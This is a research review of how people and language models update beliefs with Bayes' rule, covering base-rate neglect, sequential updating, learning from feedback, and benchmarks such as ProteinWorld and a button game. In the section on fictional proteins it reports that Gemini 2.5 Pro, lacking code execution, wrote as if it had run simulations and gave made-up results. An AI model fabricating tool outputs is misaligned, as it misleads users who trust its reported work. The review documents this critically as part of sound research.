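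But this theory describes how people misread the signal. In the cab problem, someone who treated an 80% signal as a 76% one and used the prior correctly would answer 35%, which is too low, whereas people's actual answers are far too high. The theory also requires an exponent below 1, but Agranov and Reshidi got 1.78 when they fitted the same curve to their participants who had a stated prior. The theory may well be right about single signals with a 50:50 prior, but base-rate neglect needs a separate explanation.

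Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked participants how sure they were of their own answers and found that less certain people gave answers closer to 50%. They call this doubt *cognitive uncertainty*. This pattern fits conservatism well, since hesitant people would stop short of 97%. Cognitive uncertainty can't by itself produce the typical error in the cab problem, because it would move answers from 41% towards 50% but not past it.

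Agranov and Reshidi reanalysed 2,866 of Enke and Graeber's answers and found that this uncertainty could not account for their own findings about difficulty. The accuracy of the prior and the signal, and the gap between them, predicted errors about as well with uncertainty taken into account as without it. People did not report more uncertainty when the accuracies were higher, and they reported less when the gap was wider, so some were confident about problems they got badly wrong. However, a self-rating is a rough measure of uncertainty, and a better one might explain more.

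Complexity is the third possible explanation, but researchers define it differently. Agranov and Reshidi call a problem difficult when small changes in accuracy make a large difference to the posterior. This explains why 95% and 85% are harder to combine than 85% and 80%, but not why people do much worse with a prior and a signal than with two simultaneous signals, since the calculation is identical. They estimate that difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the error in the harder version of the cab problem, and that the order in which the information arrives accounts for most of the rest. In a later version of the paper, Agranov and Reshidi (2025) say they aim to identify which problems people get wrong, not the psychological mechanism.

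Others measure complexity by the number of possible states. Agranov and Reshidi describe work in which people underreacted when there were only two states and overreacted when there were more. If that pattern holds generally, experiments have so often found underinference partly because they used two urns.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain several of these patterns with one model. In it, people begin with an expectation from experience and adjust it only for the features of the problem they attend to. Someone who neglects one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, while someone who neglects several can overreact to both. Their own experiments support the model, but it is so flexible that the strength of this evidence depends largely on measuring attention separately from the errors the model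 is supposed to explain.

People's errors also depend on the question they are asked. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), circulated earlier as a discussion paper (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), found that participants underreacted to signals when they judged which underlying state was true, but overreacted to the same signals when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. The study attributes the gap largely to the different shortcuts people use for the two questions. Misperceiving the strength of a signal would not easily explain the gap on its own, because the signal was equally strong both times.

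## Several signals in a row and learning from feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, people were given a prior and then saw one signal or one batch of signals. But evidence often arrives in pieces, and the prior for each new piece is whatever the person believed after the last one. This doesn't change the final posterior of someone who follows Bayes' rule, because multiplying the likelihood ratios one at a time gives the same result as multiplying them all at once. But it matters a lot if people underweight their priors, because they then underweight all the earlier evidence too.

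### When the posterior becomes the next prior

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, work out what follows. They take Grether's formula with full weight on the signal and a weight α below 1 on the prior, and assume that each posterior serves as the prior for the next signal:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + log of the new likelihood ratio

A signal counts fully when it arrives. After one more signal its weight is α, then α², then α³, so early evidence fades.

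Suppose α is 0.5, the starting belief is 50%, and every signal has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first signal brings the odds to 4. Before applying the second signal, the person in effect takes the square root of those odds, so her odds end up at 8 instead of 16.

| Signals seen | Bayes' rule | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in favour | 80% | 80% |
| 2 in favour | 94% | 89% |
| 3 in favour | 98% | 92% |
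| 10 in favour | 99.9999% | 94% |
| 10 in favour, then 1 against | 99.9996% | 50% |

The weights 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so an endless run of agreeing signals moves her belief only as far as two signals at full weight would. Those two signals give odds of 16 to 1, so her belief never exceeds 94%. In general, her log-odds can't exceed the log of one signal's likelihood ratio, divided by 1 − α.

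In the last row, a single contrary signal takes her from 94% to 50%, because with α = 0.5 the newest signal always outweighs all the earlier ones together. If the signals are right 80% of the time, she will lean towards the wrong hypothesis 20% of the time, however much evidence she has seen.

Benjamin and colleagues show that, in general, such beliefs are too moderate on average and also move too much. Both occur in the earlier symmetric example, with a prior of 15% and a signal that is right 80% of the time. Someone who ignores the prior completely goes to 80% or 20%. By the measures introduced earlier, her expected movement is 0.124 instead of the correct 0.028, and her uncertainty rises from 0.128 to 0.16 when it should fall.

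She also goes up from 15% to 20% after a signal against the hypothesis. Benjamin and colleagues prove that a milder version of this happens at any α below 1. If a belief is strong enough and a supporting signal is weak enough, the signal weakens the belief. They find some evidence of this in a 1992 experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky. Participants knew there was a 90% chance that a coin was biased towards heads, landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it had the opposite bias. After learning that 6 of 10 spins were heads, the median participant put the chance of a heads bias at 70%, when it should have risen to 95%. Underweighting the signal can't explain this drop, because someone who ignored the spins would have stayed at 90%.

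How much this matters depends on α. In eight experiments that collected a new estimate after each sample, the average weight was 0.88 on the prior (α) and 0.53 on the signal. With those weights, the ceiling is 99.8% if signals are right 80% of the time, and 86% if they are right 60% of the time. The weight of 0.88 is much higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Benjamin found for priors the experimenter stated, so people seem to trust a belief they have just formed more than a base rate they have just read.

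Benjamin and colleagues assume that each posterior becomes the next prior, which they acknowledge is risky. People might instead pool all their signals and update once from the original prior. Two studies tested pooling and found evidence against it, but nobody had directly tested the assumption itself. The model also needs an assumption about how people expect to update in future, and there was no evidence on this. Benjamin and colleagues suppose that people expect to follow Bayes' rule. Someone with that expectation may keep paying for cheap signals because she believes the next few will settle the question, so a lower price can leave her worse off.

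### Beads in mirror-image orders

In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues tested the model's predictions in two online experiments. One of two boxes contained mostly blue beads and the other mostly green. The more common colour made up 51%, 60% or 90% of the box. Participants saw eight beads from a hidden box and estimated which box it was before the first bead and after each one. Earlier beads stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Accuracy affected a $5 bonus. The researchers told participants that the draws were random, but had fixed the sequences in advance so that the same beads appeared in one order on one trial and in reverse on another.

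Under Bayes' rule, the order of the beads doesn't affect the final answer. The 151 participants in the first experiment gave the correct box a higher final probability when most of the beads favouring it came late, and the difference grew as the order became more lopsided. The 116 participants in the second experiment showed the same recency effect. The model also predicts that people change their log-odds less when a bead agrees with what they already believe. The first experiment supported this prediction, but in the second only one of the two main groups clearly showed the effect.

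The neglect was mild. In the first experiment, 93% of participants had a fitted prior weight above roughly 0.75. But Ashinoff and colleagues had excluded five people whose answers best fitted a rule of using only the latest bead, on the grounds that they weren't doing the task as intended. If some of the five were sincerely trying to do the task, the results understate how severe the neglect can be.

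These results are a problem for the idea that people neglect base rates because statistics seem pallid or irrelevant, since the prior here came from the same kind of beads as the new signal. Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people have a noisy sense of their own current belief, so it is reasonable for them to rely on it less. Augenblick and colleagues proposed the same explanation for the signal. In support of a noisy prior, participants with lower prior weights gave more variable answers when they saw an identical run of beads again (a correlation of −0.46). Careless answering could also produce variable answers, but simulations suggested that it would not have lowered the fitted weights.

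For the second experiment, the researchers sought out people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas. The 34 high scorers had lower prior weights than the 57 low scorers, but the groups did not differ on the direct measures of recency. Across all 116 people, the correlation between questionnaire score and prior weight was −0.25, so any link with unusual beliefs is weak.

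### Merging two positive tests

People also have trouble combining two posteriors. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait. Of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent both among babies with the trait and among babies without it. If a baby tests positive on both, the chance that it has the trait is 98.3%.

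This surprised many of the authors' colleagues, including some who knew probability theory well. The 20% is stronger evidence than it sounds, because the baby's chance was only 1% before the test. Moving the odds from 1:99 to 1:4 takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, and moving them from 1:99 to 7:3 takes one of 231. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 58:1.

The same calculation can be written with the two posteriors:

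odds after both tests = (odds after A × odds after B) / prior odds

Each posterior already includes the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and the division removes the extra copy. When a condition is rare, this means dividing by a very small number. If the two posteriors stay at 70% and 20%, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of babies with the trait | Likelihood ratio of a positive B | Chance after both positives |
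|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 98% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 92% |
| 20% | 1 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 37% |

At a base rate of 20%, test B tells us nothing, and at 50% its "positive" result is evidence against the trait.

Piccione and Rubinstein gave three versions of the problem to 281 students in New York and at the University of East Anglia, describing the base rate only as "a very small proportion". Even counting as correct any answer that would be right for a base rate of up to 5%, only 1% to 3% of students were correct. About 60% used one of four simple rules. The most common was to average the two figures, which gives 45% in the example. Others took the higher figure (70%), multiplied the two (14%), or multiplied the two chances of a false alarm and subtracted the result from one (76%). Only about a fifth gave an answer above the higher figure, so most students treated the second positive result as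 adding nothing or even as counting against the trait.

Bar-Hillel's participants had averaged her two witnesses in much the same way. Ignoring the base rate makes people too confident in the cab problem but far too doubtful here. The students had no financial reason to be accurate, and some may have doubted that the tests were independent, although the question explained plainly that they were.

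### Two hundred rounds of feedback

The students in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey never found out whether they were right. Someone who works with the same kind of signal every day might notice that it misleads her. *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, reviews earlier studies, which suggested that people use base rates more when they learn them from experience. In a 1982 study, participants used the base rate after seeing both the signal and the outcome in each case, but not when they saw only the outcomes and read how reliable the signal was. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel found no experiment that gave people all the numbers and then let them learn from feedback on the same problem, so it was unclear whether experience would correct a mistake prompted by the numbers.

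Esponda and colleagues ran that experiment with the cab problem's numbers. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and a test identified successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. In each round the computer picked a project at random, and participants stated the chance of success if the test was positive and if it was negative. They then saw the test result and the outcome. A list of all past rounds stayed on the screen. Participants answered in every round up to round 100 and every tenth round after that, and accuracy affected their chance of winning $25. Sixty-four students knew the 15% success rate and the test's 80% accuracy. Another 64, the control group, faced the same projects and test without knowing either number.

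In the first round, 56% of the students who knew the numbers answered 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, which is perfect base-rate neglect. Just 5% gave the correct answers of 41% and 4%. This group's average answer after a positive test was 64% in the first round, 53% by round 100 and 54% at round 200. The control group, which did not have the numbers and could only guess at first, started at an average of 60% and fell to 47% by round 100 and 46% at round 200. The students who knew the numbers thus ended 13 points above the correct answer, compared with 5 points for the control group.

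The informed students' final answers were split, with 34% still within ten points of perfect neglect and 36% within ten points of the frequencies they had actually observed. In the control group, 59% were that close to the observed frequencies. Nearly all of the difference between the groups came from students who began with perfect neglect. Esponda and colleagues report that these students averaged 61% at the end, while the other informed students averaged 45%, about the same as the control group.

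The feedback was more than enough to correct them. In 200 rounds, a typical student saw about 59 positive tests, of which about 24 were successes. That result is roughly three billion times as likely if the true success rate is 41% as it is if the rate is 80%.

### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues also tested whether students who begin with perfect neglect are simply worse at learning. They ran a version in which the computer told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, without hinting at the right ones. Those who had begun with perfect neglect now ended at 45%, close to the 41% of everyone else in that version, so they could learn from the feedback once they had a reason to doubt their answers.

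| What participants had | Number of people | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 64 | 54% |
| No numbers | 64 | 46% |
| The numbers and a message that the first answer was wrong | 70 | 43% |
| The numbers and a running table of results | 59 | 44% |
| No numbers and a running table of results | 59 | 41% |

Another pair of groups could lock in their answers at any point and stop seeing feedback, though doing so did not let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, and 4% saw all 200. Of those who didn't know the numbers, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. Hardly anyone had worked out the correct answer of 41%, which would have made feedback unnecessary. Locking in is an imperfect measure of attention in the main experiment, where students couldn't stop the feedback and may have half-watched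 it.

The running table in the last two rows showed how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred, with the percentages worked out. Every 20 rounds, students had to type the figures back in. They could have worked out everything in the table themselves from the list of past rounds, yet the table brought both groups close to 41%.

Esponda and colleagues used these results to separate stubbornness from inattention. In their model, a person's belief is a weighted average of her first answer and the frequency she has observed:

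belief = (η × first answer + σ × n × observed frequency) / (η + σ × n)

Here n is the number of relevant cases, η is the number of cases she thinks her first answer is worth, and σ is the share of the feedback she takes in. They assumed that σ was 1 for people with the running table, estimated η from those people, and then estimated σ in the main experiment. For positive tests, η was 4.2 with the numbers and 2.2 without, and σ was 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. Informed students thus learned about as much from 59 positive tests as a fully attentive person would learn from six, and the control group learned about as much as such a person would from eleven. By this estimate, lower attention accounts for roughly half of the gap between the groups at round 200, and greater confidence in the first answer accounts for the rest. This split assumes that the table changed only attention.

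A different task gave a similar result. It looked like a choice between a safe $6 and a gamble, but one option could never pay less than the other. After 99 rounds with feedback, 57% of people who knew the payoffs chose the better option, compared with 75% of those who didn't know them. When a more convoluted description made people less sure of their first answers, the figures were 70% and 73%. So the mistakes that persist despite feedback may mainly be those people feel sure are right.

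Students could also have moved towards 41% by copying the observed frequency without understanding why 80% was wrong. To test this, Esponda and colleagues first showed both main groups a summary of 1,000 rounds, which brought almost everyone close to the right answers. They then gave both groups a new problem with all the numbers but no feedback. The chance of success was 95%, and the test was right 85% of the time. After a negative test, the correct answer is 77%, and perfect neglect gives 15%.

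This time the students who had known the numbers all along did better, averaging 41% against the control group's 30%. Perfect neglect accounted for 17% of their answers and 38% of the control group's. The control students had learned the answer to the first problem more accurately, but they had never seen their own method of using a base rate give a wrong answer.

Even among those who had, the lesson often did not carry over. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, studied a more basic principle, that a positive signal should raise a belief and a negative one should lower it. Someone who goes from 15% to 20% after a negative test violates this principle. Most participants violated it at first and learned to follow it from feedback, but when the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned it still followed it.

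## Language models on problems where every number is given

The students in Esponda and colleagues' experiment learned less from feedback when they knew all the numbers from the start. Researchers have also given language models problems that state every number. A *language model* is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models.

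How well a model does depends heavily on how much it can write before it answers. An *immediate answer* has no written working. With *short reasoning*, the model first writes a few lines of working. With *extended reasoning*, it first writes at length, often thousands of words, as its developers have trained it to do. Many recent models have a setting that controls the length of this phase.

### The arithmetic behind a posterior

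With the long form of Bayes' rule, the cab problem takes six steps: two subtractions, two multiplications, an addition and a division. The odds form fits all this into two written lines:

15 × 80 : 85 × 20 = 1,200 : 1,700 = 12 : 17

12 / (12 + 17) = 41%

A model that writes these lines has to get only one small step right at a time, because each result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation within the fixed number of layers that each token passes through, before it writes the "4" of "41%". More hypotheses make this harder. With eight, even the first probability depends on all eight likelihoods, because the denominator is a sum over all the hypotheses.

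A model can repeat the witness's 80% without doing any arithmetic. If it gives that answer immediately, it may be unable to do the calculation without writing it out, which is different from treating the base rate as irrelevant. Researchers can distinguish the two failings by letting the same model write out its working and checking whether the error disappears. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, can answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. They estimate that the question length at which frontier models reach this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

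### Famous problems and remembered answers

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave twelve well-known problems to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with no reasoning phase. It got six right, and all twelve of its answers were ones a person might give. According to *Effective Generative AI* (2024), GPT-3's answer to the cab problem was accurate and took account of the base rate, which few people manage.

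But Binz and Schulz then asked how likely it was that the cab was black. In their version 15% of the cabs are Blue and 85% are Green, so the answer should be zero. GPT-3 answered 20%, which may have come from the witness's error rate, also 20% in the usual story. A model that had used the shares of the two colours to work out the answer to the original question should not have made this mistake.

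Binz and Schulz point out that GPT-3's training text may have included these problems or similar ones. The cab problem has appeared with its answer in textbooks and articles for decades. A model trained on many copies of the problem followed by "41%" can predict that answer without calculating it.

Changing the numbers is a simple way to check whether a model has memorised the answer. Suppose 30% of the cabs are Green and a witness who is right 70% of the time says the cab was Green. The odds are then 30 × 70 : 70 × 30, so the chance that the cab was Green is 50%. A model that repeats the memorised answer would output 41%, and one that uses only the witness's accuracy would output 70%. A model that has memorised the method would pass, which is fair because anyone solving such a problem applies a known method to new numbers.

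Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on sixteen questions from psychology, including one adapted from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study of engineers and lawyers. Each model was prompted to give an answer, then a confidence rating, then an explanation of fewer than 50 words. The answers were therefore immediate, because an explanation written after an answer can't affect it.

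GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the rational answer to the base-rate question in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus made the typical human error in 10 runs and was wrong in some other way in the other 90. Since every run repeated the same question, a perfect score shows that a model was consistent, not that it would solve 100 different problems. The original experiment also states no likelihoods, so a question based on it is a better test of whether a model uses the base rate than of whether it can calculate.

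Across all ten questions about beliefs, the large models of 2023 and 2024 gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and about 24 points more often than smaller models of the same generation. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

Telling a model to be rational helped much less. When Bini and colleagues asked the models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of rational answers to these questions rose by about three points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 points. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, none of which has a separate reasoning phase. Their judgement tasks mixed base-rate questions with others, such as ones about sunk costs, so the effect on base-rate neglect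 alone could differ.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before they reply, and researchers have begun to generate new problems that no model can have seen.

### An error that passed its own check

Writing out the working doesn't help if the method is wrong. In *DIAG*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work on training small models to do mathematics. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items, and 5% of its items are defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 3% of its items are defective. If an item is defective, what is the chance that machine A made it?

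The odds are 60 × 5 : 40 × 3 = 300 : 120 = 5 : 2, so the answer is 5/7, or 71%. The model answered 5/8, or 62.5%. Its four-step solution said that it could compare the two defect rates directly because the item was already known to be defective. It then calculated 5/(5 + 3), without using the production shares of 60% and 40%. This is complete base-rate neglect, and the stated reason resembles the one that many people seem to have, that a base rate stops mattering once there is evidence about the particular case.

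The model then checked its answer by noting that 5/8 + 3/8 = 1. This check can't fail. For any two positive numbers a and b,

a / (a + b) + b / (a + b) = (a + b) / (a + b) = 1

The sum would be 1 even if the defect rates were wrong, the model had mixed up the machines, or it had used unrelated numbers.

The averaging property described earlier can reveal errors in the posteriors. When each posterior is multiplied by how often its signal occurs, the results must add up to the prior. Machine A makes 60% of all items, so its shares of the defective and the sound items, weighted by how common each type is, must average 60%.

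| Item | How often it occurs | Chance that A made it, by Bayes' rule | Chance by the model's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 4.2% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| Sound | 95.8% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| Weighted average | | 60% | 50% |

The model went wrong by comparing the defect rates directly, which gives 50%. This method would be correct if each machine made half of the items.

Chen and colleagues used a larger model to write a follow-up question that would expose the error. The defect rates stay the same, but machine A now makes only 1% of the items and machine B makes 99%. The shortcut still gives 62.5%, almost 40 times the correct answer, which falls to 1.66%. In the original question the shortcut was only nine points off, so a reader could easily have found it plausible.

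The error came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are small by current standards. One example can't show how often such models leave out the prior. Chen and colleagues built their follow-ups only from questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. The same model had therefore also solved the machine problem at least once, so its error doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

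### Asking models to count cases

Natural frequencies help people so much that they seem worth trying on models. Araya tried them in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (February 2025), using a puzzle for schoolchildren. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book next to the cat. The cat says, "It is not next to me." The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't.

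In 90 of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat, and in 18 of those 90 the cat falsely says it is elsewhere. In 9 of the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says the card is elsewhere. The cat therefore says this in 27 cases, and the card is next to it in 18 of them, or about 67%.

Araya first gave the puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 without any hint. The second prompt instructed them to use natural frequencies, the third to represent the cases as 100 plastic blocks, and the fourth to colour the blocks as well. Gemini wrote about 200 to 500 words each time, while the other two used extended reasoning.

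| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.0 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Right book once, wrong book once | Wrong book | Correct |
| Natural frequencies | Right book, faulty argument | Correct | Right book, but 50% instead of 67% |
| 100 blocks | Right book, faulty argument | Correct | Correct |
| Coloured blocks | Right book, faulty argument | Correct | Correct, with some colours wrong |

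No model used counts unless told to, and even then they often went back to percentages. DeepSeek R1 switched between the two formats for more than 7,000 words before arriving at 50%. With the blocks, Gemini found the 18 cases in which the cat lies but left out the 9 in which it makes the same statement truthfully, so it could not work out the probability.

Araya compares this with the Einstellung effect, the habit that Weber and colleagues think leads students to turn counts back into percentages. But the evidence is thin, because there was only one puzzle and each model answered each prompt about once. The models also had to work out from a list of coordinates which book was next to the cat, a task unrelated to probability.

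It is also unclear why counts would help a model that can already use Bayes' rule. Counts help people largely by removing multiplications, but in this puzzle the model has to do those multiplications to get the counts. After the hint about natural frequencies, o3-mini first solved the puzzle with Bayes' rule in percentages, then repeated the solution with 1,000 cases. The hint may have helped just by indicating what kind of problem this was.

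### Fictional proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of immediate answers with extended reasoning. Its test, ProteinWorld, generates a new fictional world each time, so a model can't have seen the answer before. Each world has eight invented proteins with eight measurable attributes, and six experiments that reveal something about those attributes. The model receives the prior probability of each protein, how its attributes vary and what each experiment showed. It must then give a probability for each protein.

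In the simple version, each attribute follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose average and spread depend on the protein, and an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. A protein's likelihood is the height of its curve at that value. In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, an experiment gives a value of −1.47. The height there is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.012 for one called Nebulase, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 29. The other two proteins are practically ruled out.

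| Protein | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B, immediate answer | Gemma 4 31B, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 96.7% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 3.3% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| The other two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The immediate answer ranks the proteins correctly but gives odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. In Grether's formula, that is a weight of about 0.17 on the signal. Because the priors were equal, base-rate neglect can't explain the error. Filbry and colleagues found that recent models sometimes gave the leading protein too little probability and sometimes too much, so this one example doesn't show that the model always underinfers.

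The full test had five worlds, and each of the eight proteins was the right answer once, for a total of 40 runs with up to six experiments each. Filbry and colleagues gave it to five models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4 from 2024, and Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 35B from 2026. They measured the distance from the correct posterior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all proteins of [correct probability × ln(correct probability / model's probability)]

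The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and very large if the model gives almost no probability to a protein that is still possible.

When they answered immediately, all five models were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The two older models did no better than guessing. A program used each model's probabilities to choose the next experiment, so one bad update could lead to a less useful experiment. By the end, every model's probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

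When the three 2026 models reasoned at length, their divergence was close to zero however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The models wrote down the right likelihoods and combined them correctly. The remaining errors were slips in calculating the height of a curve, or cases where a model reached its text limit before the last step. These models could evidently apply Bayes' rule, and their immediate answers failed because they lacked room to calculate.

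Extended reasoning was also wasteful. After reaching the correct posterior, the models often went on checking their arithmetic for thousands of tokens.

### When the likelihoods have no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and most experiments give noisy readings. No formula gives the likelihoods, so the usual approach is to simulate many random proteins of each kind and average the probability of the observed results across them.

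Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with extended reasoning. It set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as the right method. It could not run code, but in the example below it wrote as though it had and reported made-up results. When instructed not to simulate, it used averages in place of whole distributions and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein.

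| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | | 1.1 | 4.9 | close to 0 |

The second attempt has a much higher divergence than the first because it contains two zeros, even though it looks closer to the truth because it gives the right protein the highest probability. Filbry and colleagues count each zero as one in a million to keep the divergence finite. The heavy penalty makes sense, because no later experiment can raise a probability of zero.

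Not all models invent simulation results. In the same situation, Gemma 4 31B wrote that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. With code, Gemini matched the Bayesian program's performance across the 40 runs. Someone who needs a posterior from complicated likelihoods should therefore let the model run code, and be suspicious of any simulation results from a model that can't.

### Probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit

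A model's posterior means little if its probabilities break the basic rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues checked models for such violations using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The earlier example relied on a bad plan for updating, but these bets rely on probabilities that contradict one another at a single moment. The models had to forecast real events in this test, so they supplied the probabilities themselves.

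In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro with low reasoning effort put the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election at 50%, and the chance that someone other than a Democrat wins at 55%. Anyone who buys a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices spends $1.05 and gets back exactly $1. The model also gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 at some point in 2026, and a 90% chance of closing below $140. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because every price below $140 is also below $150.

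Of the 30 scenarios, ten paired an event with its opposite, ten used a series of thresholds, and ten asked about the same event in different words. When each question had its own conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B gave exploitable answers more than half the time in nearly every category. When all of a scenario's questions came in one conversation, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and a single scenario for Gemma.

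The high contradiction rate across separate conversations is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. Filbry and colleagues counted any contradiction, even of one percentage point, and the models' answers had a random element, so two answers to the same question could have differed by enough to count. The low rate within a conversation is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a model that has just answered 35% only has to subtract from 100 to stay consistent. But consistency within a conversation is enough for ProteinWorld, where the model gets all the information and gives all its probabilities in one conversation.

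### Gathering evidence and combining it

In most of these tests the model received its evidence and only had to combine it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players also choose what to observe. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three are red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without knowing how many there will be, and up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round. The player then has to say which button is biased.

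Each button starts with a probability of 25%. A red light has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of the button that was pressed, so one red light raises that button's probability to 37.5%. A green light has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one green light lowers the probability from 25% to about 6%. One green light therefore outweighs two red ones, but three red ones slightly outweigh it. A player who only counts red lights will often pick the wrong button.

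The researchers measured separately how much players lost by combining the evidence badly and by choosing presses badly. For the first, they calculated how often the most probable button, given the results of a player's presses, was the right one, and subtracted the player's own success rate. For the second, they compared the same calculated rate with that of a program trained to press buttons almost optimally.

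Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400. People found the biased button in about 61% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well, and the top quarter of people scored about seven points higher. The other models included GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek and Qwen models, all from 2024 or 2025. Models with an adjustable reasoning phase played at both low and high effort, so this study comes closest to comparing short with extended reasoning.

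Models did better when they reasoned more, and nearly all of the gain came from combining the evidence better. The best reasoning models matched people at combining evidence and sometimes did better. A Bayesian player would improve with every additional round, but models with little or no reasoning did about as well in short games as in long ones, so they gained almost nothing from the extra evidence.

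Reasoning only slightly improved the models' choice of presses. At high reasoning effort, the best models performed nearly as well as the lower three-quarters of people but much worse than the top quarter. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a later version of the study, reports the same pattern.

Across models, success had a correlation of −0.99 with the loss from combining evidence and −0.47 with the loss from choosing presses. The first correlation was bound to be strong, because the two losses add up to a model's total shortfall and the models differed little in how well they chose presses. The loss from combining evidence therefore accounted for almost all of the differences between models.

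In the game, models also only have to pick the most probable button, which is easier than giving its probability. Gemma 4's immediate answer of 64% for Xylocorein would have counted as a success here because Xylocorein was the right protein. Neither this study nor ProteinWorld included the strongest models of late 2026, so neither shows how accurate those models' immediate answers would be.

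## Whether language models agree with their own stated probabilities

The cab problem, ProteinWorld and the button game each have a correct posterior because their designers chose the probabilities. In most real questions, such as whether a negotiation will succeed after a new offer, nobody knows the exact probabilities. But a researcher can ask a language model for its prior probability that the negotiation will succeed. The researcher also asks how likely such an offer would be if the negotiation were going to succeed, and how likely if it were going to fail. These three numbers imply a posterior, which the researcher compares with the posterior the model states when asked directly.

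Suppose a model gives a prior of 30% and likelihoods of 60% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, a posterior of 56%. If the model states a posterior of 75%, its numbers are inconsistent, but the comparison doesn't show which are wrong. A posterior of 75% would follow from the same likelihoods with a prior of 50%, or from the same prior with a likelihood ratio of 7.

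The comparison tests consistency, not accuracy. A model that answered 50% to every question would be perfectly consistent, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a prior of 50% unchanged. The averaging property described earlier has the same limit, so *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian learning.

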